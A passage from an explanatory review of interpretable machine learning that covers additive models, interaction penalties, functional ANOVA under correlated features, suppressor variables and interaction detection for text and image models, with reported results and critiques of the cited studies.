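|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use of appliances | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 | 1.188 |
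| Bicycle rentals | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 | 0.157 |
| Californian house prices | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.229 |
| Wine quality | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.465 |
| Release year of songs | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.881 |
| Higgs (higher is better) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.740 |

For appliances, every version with interactions did worse than the one without. For bicycle rentals, adding pairwise interactions reduced the error by two thirds, mainly because of the interaction between hour and working day. Demand peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days, but is steady throughout the afternoon on other days. The combined effect of hour and working day accounts for more than half of the variance.

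The dense network beat SIAN only on the song and Higgs data, the two largest datasets. Enouen and Liu infer that these datasets contain important interactions among more than five features. Their comparison casts doubt on this, because NODE-GA2M, a model built from a smooth kind of decision tree, did better on both datasets (0.806 and 0.811) than SIAN with interactions of up to five features, even though NODE-GA2M models interactions only between pairs. SIAN's subnetworks are much smaller than the dense network, which may partly explain why SIAN did worse.

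### The asthma rule

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Di Cecco explains that this pattern was real, because hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma as urgent cases and the extra care reduced their risk. A program that used such a model to decide whom to admit could have turned away the patients who most needed treatment.

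Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the rule improves predictions for any patients who went through the same triage. Doctors could see the rule in the additive model because the effect of asthma was a separate term. A dense network could learn the same rule without the rule being visible anywhere in it. Once doctors have found the rule, they can delete the term, although other features may still reveal who has asthma.

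Additive structure did not reduce accuracy here. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) trained a dense network on the same data on 14,199 patients, then fitted an additive model to the network's outputs. Both models had an AUC of 0.822.

Enouen and Liu found a similar pattern in intensive care. The Glasgow Coma Scale measures how alert a patient is, with 15 as the highest score. In their model, the risk of death fell as the score rose to 13, then increased at 14 and 15. They think patients with slightly lower scores received special care. They warn that non-experts may mistake such a curve for a causal effect, since readers still need medical knowledge to recognise that it is misleading.

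### Penalising interactions instead of forbidding them

Neural additive models rule out interactions before training starts. Di Cecco instead trains a dense network with a penalty on interactions, called the quadrilateral loss. It uses the four-corner difference in the version that swaps one feature against all the others together. For two inputs x and x′, the difference for feature i is

Qᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ taken from x′) − f(x′ with xᵢ taken from x) + f(x′)

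Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the average of Qᵢ². At each step, the algorithm pairs the examples at random and calculates the penalty for four randomly chosen features. With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary dense network, and as λ grows, the network gets closer to additive. Like the four-corner test, the penalty works for ReLU networks.

We can see why Qᵢ measures every interaction that involves feature i by assuming the features are independent and averaging Qᵢ over many choices of x′ while keeping x fixed.

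1. The first two terms become f(x) minus its average over xᵢ. This leaves every functional ANOVA term that contains xᵢ, namely its main effect and all its interactions.
2. The last two terms become the overall average minus the average output with xᵢ fixed. This is the main effect of xᵢ with a minus sign.
3. The main effects cancel, so the total is the sum of all interactions that involve xᵢ, whatever their order.

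Squaring Qᵢ prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. For independent features, a quarter of the average of Qᵢ² equals the variance of all interactions that involve xᵢ. For dependent features, Di Cecco uses the decomposition that underlies interventional Shapley values to prove that the average of Qᵢ over x′ is still a sum of interactions.

The table shows results on the Californian house prices for a network with one hidden layer. The interaction figures are averages of Qᵢ² over all eight features.

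| λ | Measured interaction | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.855 | 0.370 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.378 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.399 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| 300 | 0.0001 | 0.470 |

The smallest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the error by only 2%. Most of the interaction in the unpenalised network therefore contributed little to its accuracy. Removing the rest raised the error much more.

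Di Cecco also applied the penalty to a larger network, with two hidden layers, on the same data. With λ = 1 its error was 0.328, between the dense network's 0.282 and the neural additive model's 0.388. Additive networks fitted in several ways had errors near 0.39, which Di Cecco interprets as the lowest error any additive model can reach on this dataset. But an additive model of one-split trees in the same study had an error of 0.338, so the limit must be lower than 0.39. Nearly half of the gap between the neural additive model and the dense network therefore came from how the additive model fitted its curves. Di Cecco suggests that the trees can follow sharp boundaries in California's geography that smooth networks blur.

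### When fewer interactions improve accuracy

On a dataset of 1,599 red wines, the penalty improved accuracy because the interactions it removed had been overfitting the data. Di Cecco trained the network from ten random starting points, with and without the penalty, and the error fell in all ten cases for every λ tested between 0.3 and 3. At λ = 3, the average error fell from 0.480 to 0.454, and the measured interaction fell by about a factor of ten.

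The benefit was less reliable elsewhere. On concrete strength, only the smallest penalty helped, and only in eight of ten seeds. The best exactly additive model beat the dense network on three of six datasets. The largest difference was on concrete, where the one-split trees had an error of 32.3, compared with 64.2 for the dense network.

Additive models also generally did better on three small medical datasets, with 303 to 768 patients each. With λ = 1, the AUC rose from 0.812 to 0.838 for diabetes and from 0.895 to 0.924 for heart disease. Di Cecco states that every additive method beat the dense network on all three datasets, but in the published figures for diabetes progression, the one-split trees had a higher error (0.332) than the dense network (0.320).

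Choosing λ for accuracy alone can defeat its purpose. On the Californian data, an automatic search chose a λ of about 0.06, which reduced the error to 0.301 by giving up most of the additivity. Di Cecco therefore recommends first deciding how much interaction is acceptable. Across the six datasets, a fixed λ of 1 left an average of 15% of the dense network's measured interaction.

### Which interactions survive the penalty?

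Because the penalty has a separate value for each feature, Di Cecco could track each feature's interactions during training. In one run on the Californian data, latitude and longitude started with the largest values, about 0.9 each, and the penalty reduced both more than a thousandfold. Average household occupancy started with the smallest value, 0.011, but fell only to 0.0019 and ended with the largest.

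Over 20 runs on four datasets, the rank correlation between a feature's initial and final interaction averaged 0.25 and ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. Di Cecco concludes that the size of an interaction in an ordinary network poorly predicts whether a penalised network will keep it, and warns against using rankings based on that size to choose pairs for a GA2M.

The correlation supports the first conclusion better than the warning. All the final values in the Californian run were tiny, and the interactions that remain under a strong penalty aren't necessarily those that help predictions most. In the same housing data, the pairs that Neural Interaction Detection ranked highest, led by latitude and longitude, improved predictions.

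The evidence for the penalty comes from small networks and tables with at most 13 features. Calculating the penalty roughly tripled the training time. The random sampling cannot detect interactions smaller than about 0.0001, so it cannot confirm that a network is exactly additive.

### Curves too jagged to read

Di Cecco warns that forcing a model to be exactly additive can make it harder to understand. If the outcome depends on an interaction, an additive model can approximate it only by changing the shape of each feature's curve, and the best fit may need curves with many sharp turns. The original neural additive model has special units for learning jumpy curves.

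Andrey Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of several features can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. But these one-variable functions generally cannot be smooth, and in the standard constructions they look like fractals. A function can therefore be hard to read even if it has only one input.

The theorem is only an analogy, because its construction applies further functions to the sums and an additive model does not. If the features are independent, the best additive curve for each one is its ANOVA main effect, which is an average of the function's responses to that feature and is therefore smooth if those responses are. So the danger should arise mainly when features are correlated. For example, if x₂ is almost equal to sin(20x₁), an additive model can approximate x₁x₂ with the rapidly oscillating curve x₁ sin(20x₁).

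Di Cecco's remedy is a moderate λ, which leaves a small, measured amount of interaction where removing it would distort the curves most. But with any interaction left, the curve for one feature depends on the values at which the others are held. In the Californian network, the curves for latitude and longitude settled only when λ reached about 10. Di Cecco did not test whether people find the smoother, nearly additive models easier to understand.

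Error bars could help readers decide whether a bump in a curve is real, and *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) aims to provide them for EBMs. For most boosting methods, nobody knows how the fitted model varies from sample to sample as the data grow. This variation is known for a randomised version of boosting, which the paper applies to additive models.

### Explanations with a guarantee

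Additive structure can also make it feasible to prove that an explanation is correct. A sufficient explanation is a set of features for which fixing their values guarantees the same predicted class, however the other features change within a permitted range. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find the smallest sufficient set.

This is fairly easy in an additive network. Suppose a score is 2 points above the threshold for approval, and varying each of four features could lower it by at most 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 points. The first three can lower it by at most 1.7 points together, so they may vary freely, and the fourth feature alone is a sufficient explanation. A program called a verifier can find these limits by checking what a network does over a whole range of inputs. The number of checks, or queries, grows only in proportion to the number of features, although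 a single query can be slow.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that also have interactions. In these networks, the harm from letting one feature vary depends on which others vary, so ranking the features one by one no longer works. The paper proves that finding the smallest explanation is as hard in the worst case as for a general neural network, even if no interaction exceeds some fixed order. Under standard assumptions, the number of verifier queries can grow exponentially.

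The proof uses logical formulas such as "(A and B) or (C and D)". It turns each "and" into one interaction in the network, so finding the shortest explanation also solves a problem about formulas that is already known to be hard. The theorem holds for some unspecified constant order of interaction, so it does not show whether pairs alone make the problem this hard.

Refaeli and colleagues identify two exceptions, in which the number of queries again grows only linearly.

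A **strongly sufficient explanation** must hold even if a feature could take different values in different parts of the network. Suppose x₂ appears in two terms, which equal −2 and 3 when x₂ is 0, and 3 and −2 when x₂ is 1. The true sum is always 1, but the stricter test also allows −2 from both terms, a total of −4, so x₂ would have to stay fixed. This test lets the algorithm examine each term separately and add up the worst cases. The result is always a valid explanation, but a smaller one may exist.

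Sparse interactions can divide the features into small groups. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₂ with x₃, all three belong to one group. When every group is small, the algorithm can treat each one as a single unit. Different groups share no features, so the ordinary and stricter definitions coincide, and the algorithm finds the smallest explanation.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both approaches on nine tabular datasets, using networks with pairwise interactions. They compared both with two greedy searches that start with all the features and remove one at a time. The table shows the average explanation size as a percentage of the features, using the better of the two greedy results in each case.

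| Dataset | Strongly sufficient | Greedy, same network | Sparse network | Greedy, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 25.7 | 45.2 | 19.5 | 23.7 |
| Bicycle rentals | 33.5 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 29.1 |
| Breast cancer | 4.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Californian housing | 19.7 | 16.0 | 15.7 | 15.8 |
| COMPAS | 50.6 | 39.9 | 19.7 | 23.7 |
| Diabetes | 10.2 | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| German credit | 64.9 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 54.8 |
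| Heart disease | 29.1 | 27.1 | 18.9 | 24.5 |
| HELOC credit | 38.4 | 72.0 | 21.1 | 55.2 |

The sparse method found the smallest explanations on all nine datasets and was the fastest on seven. Strongly sufficient explanations were the smallest on only four datasets, but finding them was faster than greedy search on eight. For one heart patient, the strong method found an explanation with five features, while greedy search found one with eight.

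Interactions still made explanations slower to compute, though they sometimes improved accuracy. Allowing all pairs of features to interact raised accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9% on Californian housing and from 66.5% to 67.4% on COMPAS, but did not change it on heart disease. For heart disease, an explanation took about one second without interactions and more than two minutes with them. When Refaeli and colleagues allowed interactions of four features in the bicycle model, only 32% of explanations finished within an hour.

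The guarantees in the table cover only small changes, up to 0.1 standard deviations for numerical features. When Refaeli and colleagues let the features in the heart disease data vary over their full range, the average size of a strongly sufficient explanation rose from 29% to 61% of the features. They also imposed the small groups in the sparse networks, although small groups can arise without being imposed. In a check on two medical datasets, the interactions that the SIAN method detected formed groups of at most four features.

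### Do people understand additive explanations better?

Tan and colleagues tested this with 50 people who had studied machine learning or were doing doctorates in science and engineering. They trained a dense network to predict bicycle rentals, approximated it with several simpler models and showed each participant one of them. The table compares the additive curves with decision trees.

| Task | Additive, 5 features | Tree, 5 features | Additive, 2 features | Tree, 2 features |
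|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – |
| Described the rush-hour peaks | 42% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% |
| Average time in minutes | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 |

Additive curves worked better for most tasks, and participants read them faster than the larger tree. But the small tree was far better for calculating how a prediction changes, which is surprising because a change in one feature always has the same effect in an additive model. This is probably because the trees showed predictions as numbers, while participants had to read heights off a curve. Participants using a linear model with two features also did well on this task, answering 83% correctly.

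These percentages are rough because only 24 people saw the five-feature versions and 14 saw the two-feature versions. The additive explanation was easier to read partly because it left out an important interaction. Its curve for the hour of the day shows rush-hour peaks but cannot show that they occur only on working days.

The network had an error of 0.38. Its best additive approximation had an error of 0.98, and adding pairwise terms reduced that to 0.60. Tan and colleagues did not show participants a version with pairwise terms, so the study did not test whether people could use the more accurate explanation equally well.

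## Can the recovered effects be trusted when features are correlated?

Correlation between features makes the recovered effects less reliable, because averages may include inputs that never occur and the data may not determine whether an effect belongs to one feature, to another or to both together. Effects that describe a model correctly can still mislead about the world, because an accurate model may rely on a feature that is unrelated to the outcome.

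### Averages over inputs that never occur

AddNN finds the main effect of age by fixing age and averaging the network's output over the other features' values in the whole dataset, regardless of age. If one of those features is years of employment, the average includes 20-year-olds who have worked for 40 years. Partial dependence and interventional Shapley values average in the same way. Training did not determine the network's output for such people, but that output still affects the result.

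In the extreme case, two features are always equal, perhaps because the same measurement was recorded twice. Then x₁x₂ and x₁² are equal in every row of the data. The table compares these two functions with a third, for features that are 0 or 1. The effects are averages over all four combinations of feature values.

| Function | Value at (0, 1) | Value at (1, 0) | Effect of raising x₁ | Effect of raising x₂ | Four-corner difference |
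|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| x₁² | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x₂² − 2x₁² | 3 | −2 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

All three functions equal 0 when both features are 0 and 1 when both are 1, so they make identical predictions on the data. They differ only at two points that never occur, but those points make up half of the average. A network could learn any of the three, and more data of the same kind would not show which is right, so we can't use such data to tell an interaction from a main effect.

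An alternative is to average only over cases that match the fixed value, as observational Shapley values do. This avoids impossible inputs but can create false interactions. In the earlier example of x₁ + x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, this averaging gives each feature a slope of 1.8. The ordinary ANOVA formula then subtracts 1.8x₁ and 1.8x₂ from the function, which leaves an "interaction" of −0.8(x₁ + x₂) even though the function is additive.

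The shares of variance also no longer add up to 100%, because the terms are no longer orthogonal. If both features have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.8, the variance of x₁ + x₂ is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. Each main effect has a variance of 1, so each would account for 250% of the total.

### Hooker's generalised decomposition

Giles Hooker's 2007 generalised functional ANOVA handles dependent features by finding all the terms at once. The terms must add up to the function on the actual distribution of the data, and they must be hierarchically orthogonal, which means that the product of an interaction with any function of only some of its features averages to zero. An interaction between x₁ and x₂ is therefore uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone and every function of x₂ alone, but the two main effects may still be correlated with each other.

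Lengerich and colleagues give an equivalent condition. At each value of x₁, the interaction must average to zero over x₂, with each value of x₂ weighted by how often it occurs with that x₁.

Requiring only that the interaction average zero overall would not determine the features' individual effects uniquely. For example, in x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the interaction can be written as (x₁ − α)(x₂ − β), with the remaining linear terms assigned to the individual features. The interaction's average is then 0.5 + αβ. This is zero if α = 1 and β = −0.5, which gives x₁ a slope of 0.5, but it is also zero if α = −0.5 and β = 1, which gives x₁ a slope of 2.

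The full condition leaves no such freedom, as the product x₁x₂ shows. Suppose both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The constant is the average of the product, which is r. Try the main effects a(x₁² − 1) and a(x₂² − 1). When x₁ is fixed, x₁x₂ averages rx₁² and x₂² averages r²x₁² + 1 − r², so what remains after subtracting the constant and both main effects has the average

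(r − a − ar²)(x₁² − 1)

This is zero for every x₁ only if a = r/(1 + r²). The interaction's share of the variance is then ((1 − r²)/(1 + r²))².

| Correlation r | Coefficient a of each main effect | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 4.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.1% |

As r approaches 1, the interaction approaches −(x₁ − x₂)²/2, which is zero wherever the features are equal. In that limit, the decomposition assigns nothing to the interaction, which resolves part of the ambiguity. But it can't determine how to divide the main effect between the two features, because when x₂ = x₁ the function can be written as x₁², x₂² or any mixture of the two.

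A unique answer requires the features to vary with some freedom. The standard assumption is that they range over a box and that the density of the data is bounded and stays above some positive number everywhere in it, so every combination of feature values inside the box is possible. Chastaing and colleagues and Il Idrissi and colleagues later proved that a unique answer exists under other conditions on how the features depend on each other.

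### A formula for each term

Hooker defined the terms as the solution to an optimisation problem and gave no formula for them. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, supply one for continuous features under the standard assumption. They build every interaction between x₁ and x₂ from pieces of the form

P(x₁)Q(x₂)/p(x₁, x₂)

where p is the joint density of the two features, and P and Q are polynomials whose integrals over the range are zero. To check the orthogonality condition, multiply a piece by any function g(x₁) and average over the data. Averaging multiplies by p, which cancels the denominator and leaves the integral of P(x₁)g(x₁) times the integral of Q(x₂). The second integral is zero, so the product is zero however strongly the features depend on each other.

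The paper proves that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in such pieces, and that a small change in the function changes the coefficients only slightly. One can therefore find the terms by regression. In practice, this means estimating the densities from data, keeping a limited number of polynomials and fitting their coefficients to the model's outputs.

Ferrere and colleagues tried this on six real datasets, with neural networks and three other kinds of model. Using main effects and at most pairwise interactions, they reproduced at least 85% of the variance in every model's outputs. For the dense networks, the figure ranged from 88% to 99%.

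The missing variance can come from estimation error as well as from higher-order interactions. A neural additive model has no interactions, so its main effects should reproduce it completely. On the Californian house prices, they reproduced only 94% of the variance, so the other 6% was estimation error. That dataset also violates the assumption about density, because no housing districts lie in the ocean. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that they have no statistical theory for the estimates. Errors are likely to be largest where data are scarce, because the method divides by an estimated density that is close to zero there.

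### Combinations missing from the data

For categorical features, the exact decomposition by Ferrere and colleagues exists however the features depend on each other, but it is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of categories can occur. Suppose doctors never prescribe two drugs together. The data then contain patients taking neither drug, only the first, or only the second. A constant and two main effects can fit any three average outcomes exactly, so we can't tell from the data whether the drugs interact.

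The method resolves such ties in favor of simpler terms. It goes through main effects first, then pairs and larger groups, and keeps a term only if the earlier ones can't express it. In one test, the function was the sign of x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃, and x₃ always equalled x₂. The method left out x₃, although the formula uses it. If x₃ had come before x₂ in the list, the method would have left out x₂ instead.

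Main effects explained very different amounts of the models' outputs on sparse datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Variance explained by main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 22 | almost 100% |
| Connect-4 positions | 42 | 45% |
| Dota 2 game results | 113 | 36% |
| Poker hands | 10 | 0.3% |

The poker result makes sense because the value of a hand depends on how its cards match. The mushroom model looks additive on the 8,124 observed mushrooms, but there are about 10¹⁴ possible feature combinations, and it could behave quite differently on the rest.

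### Projections inside a trained network

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, extract main effects from an ordinary trained network by using the fact that its final layer is linear. They first standardise the features so that zero is each one's average. For feature k, the method then works as follows:

1. Set all the other features to zero, run the dataset through the network and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
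2. Restore the other features, set feature k to zero and record the activations again.
3. Use regression to remove whatever the second set of activations can explain, both from the first set and from the network's predictions.
4. Regress what is left of the predictions on what is left of the first set. The resulting weights convert feature k's activations into a curve.

The third and fourth steps are equivalent to an oblique projection, which measures a feature's part of the prediction and sets to zero everything the other features can express. When x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.8, it gives both features in x₁ + x₂ the correct slope of 1 instead of 1.8.

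Caicedo and colleagues tested NObSP on a network that had learned |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄) from noisy data with a fifth, irrelevant feature. The recovered curves had an average R² of 0.989 against the true ones, compared with 0.966 for a common approximation of SHAP and 0.922 for integrated gradients. That function is additive, so the test doesn't show how well NObSP separates main effects from real interactions. On nine real datasets, they also checked how well each method's ranking of features matched the effect of resetting them to a baseline. Integrated gradients did better than NObSP on eight and tied on the ninth.

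The decomposition is unique only if the activations from feature k and those from the other features have no pattern in common. If x₂ = x₁, this condition can fail, and a small penalty in the regressions then selects one of the possible decompositions. The first step of NObSP also creates unlikely combinations of feature values, as partial dependence does, although Caicedo and colleagues claim that the method avoids them. If height and weight are strongly correlated, a very tall person of average weight is already an unusual input, and the method needs the network's activations for many such inputs.

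### When fitted curves trade places

Additive models without interactions have a related problem called concurvity, in which a function of one feature is nearly equal to a sum of functions of the others. Suppose x₂ = x₁², and x₁ is symmetric around zero. The two features have zero correlation, so checking their correlation would not reveal the problem. Yet x₁², x₂ and 10x₁² − 9x₂ are all equal on the data. One model might show a strong curve for x₁ and a flat line for x₂, another might show a flat line for x₁ and a sloped line for x₂, and a third might show steep effects for both that mostly cancel. Purification can't resolve this ambiguity because these models have no interactions.

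Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) review several ambiguities of this type in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. They argue for caution in calling additive models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

One remedy is to penalise the average absolute correlation between the fitted components during training, which works for any additive model trained by gradient descent. In the example, the penalty favours putting the whole effect into one feature, because a flat component is uncorrelated with every other component. The plots become easier to read, but the choice between x₁ and x₂ is still arbitrary, and a strong penalty can reduce accuracy.

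Penalties that remove features altogether can also worsen predictions for patients with a rare disease. A feature that matters only for those patients hardly affects overall accuracy, so the model may drop it.

### Features that cancel noise

Sometimes a model needs two correlated components because one corrects the other. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defines a suppressor as a feature unrelated to the outcome but related to another feature that is informative about it. For example, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure changes with age, a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age.

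*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example with two features, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, where y is the outcome and d is an unrelated disturbance. The difference x₁ − x₂ therefore predicts the outcome perfectly. In the table, y and d are assumed to be independent and have variance 1.

| | x₁ = y + d | x₂ = d |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in the model | +1 | −1 |
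| Correlation with the outcome | 0.71 | 0 |
| Error variance of the best model without this feature | 1 | 0.5 |

An additive network would learn a falling line for x₂ as steep as the rising line for x₁. Someone who saw the two plots might conclude that a high x₂ goes with a low outcome, but x₂ on its own carries no information about the outcome. Rescaling the two components leaves their correlation at −0.71, so a strong concurvity penalty would flatten the line for x₂ and raise the error variance from 0 to 0.5.

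Other explanation methods have the same difficulty. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling a feature reduces accuracy, can assign importance to a suppressor. Pixel flipping, a standard test of whether an attribution is faithful to the model, can do the same. An explanation that assigns importance to a suppressor can therefore pass the checks researchers use to validate explanations.

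### PatternGAM

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014 to replace each weight with an activation pattern, which measures how the feature varies with the model's output ŷ:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ)/Var(ŷ)

In the example, ŷ = y, so the pattern is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Clark, Wilming and colleagues extend this idea to curves with a method called PatternGAM in *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (2025). They require that a feature receive substantial importance only if it is statistically associated with the outcome.

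The method starts from a fitted additive model and replaces xᵢ in the formula with the output of its shape function. These outputs are hard to interpret because the scale of a shape function can be arbitrary. Clark and colleagues therefore fit a separate logistic regression for each feature, with its shape function as the only input. The regression multiplies the shape function by a coefficient and adds a constant. A suppressor's coefficient is close to zero, so its rescaled shape function is nearly flat.

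Their main test used XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which the informative pixels are known. In the simplest version, as described in *EXACT* (2024), each image has a noisy background and contains either a T-shaped figure near the top left or an L-shaped figure near the bottom right. Smoothing the noise makes background pixels suppressors by correlating them with nearby pixels in the figure.

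Clark and colleagues report that PatternGAM did significantly better than popular attribution methods and the usual way of interpreting additive models. Their score measures how far the assigned importance would have to move to fall on the truly informative features, but does not penalise a method for missing some of them. It is a fair test for false positives, but it can't show how often PatternGAM overlooks informative features.

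PatternGAM may omit some informative features, partly because it can rescale a curve but not change its shape. If a feature's effect in the model is a straight line but its own association with the outcome is U-shaped, its coefficient may be zero even though the feature is informative. A rule based only on single features would also reject two independent, centred features that matter only through their product. Clark and colleagues propose treating two-feature components separately.

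They also applied the method to the COMPAS data on reoffending and to MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital patients, to separate real associations from suppression. In the model of deaths in MIMIC-IV, three features illustrate how far a shape function can depart from a feature's association with the outcome:

- One predicted death on its own, but the model did not use it once the other features were available. Clark and colleagues call it an indirect cause.
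- A classical suppressor was not informative about death, but the model used it.
- A negative suppressor was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction.

The negative suppressor has the same pattern as Simpson's paradox, and choosing between its marginal and conditional effects again requires causal knowledge. In the minimal example, x₁ is a common effect of y and d, so holding x₁ fixed creates an association between y and d, which are otherwise unrelated.

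Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that data alone cannot correct such errors, even with only two features. They modify Shapley values to use a causal diagram of the features. In one of their examples, cited by Clark and colleagues, a high body mass index appeared to lower the risk of diabetes under ordinary Shapley values and to raise it under the modified ones. The correction depends on how accurate the diagram is, and researchers often do not know the right diagram.

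### What the original curve gets right

The steep line for a suppressor still describes the model correctly. In the minimal example, the model computes x₁ − x₂, so if a faulty sensor for x₂ reads one unit too high, the prediction falls by one unit, as the line indicates. An engineer who saw only PatternGAM's flat curve might not realise that the model depends on this sensor.

The flat curve could mislead an auditor in the same way. If age is a suppressor in a medical model, changing a patient's age in the input would change the prediction, even though the flat curve suggests that the model ignores age. The original curve is the right one for checking whether the model uses age. It is misleading only as evidence about the world, for example if a doctor concludes from it that older patients are less likely to have the disease.

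Showing both curves would serve both purposes, as long as their labels make the difference clear. But even the original curve describes only one fitted model. Under concurvity, retraining could produce an equally accurate model with a very different curve, and each curve would correctly describe its own model.

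## Does the approach reach images and language models?

Functional ANOVA can describe the behaviour of image and language models, but only with features that keep a fixed meaning. Researchers can get such features by masking parts of a single input and treating each part as present or absent, or by varying a few chosen concepts inside a fixed prompt. Both methods decompose already trained models, so they do not test Zhou and colleagues' proposal to build the network as a sum of small parts.

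### Why pixels and word positions make poor features

A column of a table means the same thing in every row, so the average output for 60-year-olds is meaningful. But the seventh word of a film review may be the verb in one review and part of the film's title in another, and adding a word at the start shifts every later word. Similarly, a pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next, and an additive network with a subnetwork for each pixel would have to use the same curve for both.

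The problem is smaller when objects stay in place, as in centred images of handwritten digits. Using fewer features does not solve it. Tsang and colleagues note in their 2021 survey that images have too many pixels for pixel-by-pixel interaction detection to be practical, so existing methods work with larger segments. But a given segment still shows something different in each image.

### Treating each word as a switch

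If the analysis covers only one text, the meaning of each word stays fixed. Feature i is 1 if word i is in the input and 0 if a placeholder replaces it. The model's output is a function of these on/off features, so the four-corner test applies as usual.

Take the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", and suppose that a model gives it these invented ratings:

| | "fails" kept | "fails" masked |
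|---|---|---|
| "never" kept | 4 | −1 |
| "never" masked | −1 | 2 |

If each word is kept half the time, the constant is 1. "Never" and "fails" each have a main effect of +0.5 when kept, and their interaction adds 2 when both are present. The main effects therefore make both words look favourable, although adding either one without the other lowers the rating from 2 to −1. The interaction accounts for 89% of the variance. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this sentence in *SPEX* to show the same failure in methods that score words one at a time, which gave both words positive scores.

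### Archipelago

An earlier method, Archipelago, looks for interactions in both text and images. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, replace words with a blank token and image segments with black. The method has three steps:

1. For each pair of features, calculate the four-corner difference twice, once with everything else present and once with everything else blank. The average of the two squares is the pair's strength.
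2. Merge the strongest pairs that overlap. If "not" interacts with "very" and "very" with "bad", all three words form one group.
3. Score each group by the output when only that group is present, minus the output when everything is blank.

The last step separates the strength of an interaction from the effect of the group. "Bad" and "awful" both make a review negative, but together they may be less negative than the sum of their separate effects. Their interaction is then positive, which is confusing to a reader who expects two negative words to get a negative score. Archipelago scores the total effect of the pair, which is negative.

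On film reviews, the strongest scores correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.79 for the next best method and 0.29 for the Shapley-Taylor index. On photographs, the scores distinguished segments that belonged to the predicted object with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for integrated gradients. These tests show that the group scores match human judgement, but not that the groups are the ones that interact. The comparison with Shapley-Taylor is also uneven, because that index measures a pair's joint effect beyond the separate effects of its members, whereas people rated whole phrases.

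Merging turns two pairs that share a feature into the same group as a real three-way interaction, so the group alone doesn't show which one was present. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features, which is manageable for a sentence but requires a lot of computation for a long document.

### SPEX: finding a few strong interactions

A text of 100 words contains about 79 million sets of up to five words. SPEX avoids checking them one by one by assuming that only a few sets matter, a property called sparsity. It writes the output as

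f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| × F(T), summed over all sets of words T

where S is the set of words kept and |S ∩ T| is the number of them that are in T. This is a Fourier transform for on/off features. If each word is kept half the time, independently of the others, its terms are exactly those of functional ANOVA. Each term needs only one number, F(T), because every interaction between such features has the shape of the centred XOR. In the example, F is 2 for the pair and −0.5 for each word.

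SPEX finds the large coefficients as follows:

1. Choose 256 masking patterns and record the model's output for each. The patterns are arranged so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups, and the outputs reveal the total of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one of them.
2. Repeat with a fixed set of words switched in every pattern, so that kept words become masked and masked words become kept. A coefficient changes sign if its set T contains an odd number of the switched words. Over several such repetitions, the sign changes identify T.
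3. Subtract each coefficient found from the totals. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its group, so the search continues until it finds no more.

Switching one word at a time would identify T but take one repetition per word. SPEX instead uses an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels, to choose which sets of words to switch. This takes fewer repetitions and tolerates some wrong signs, which the many small coefficients can cause.

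For a text of 93 to 215 words, SPEX uses 41 rounds of 256 patterns, one round for the original and one for each of 40 switched versions. It does this for three groupings, so the total is 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 model runs. For a text about ten times as long, the total rises only to 43,008.

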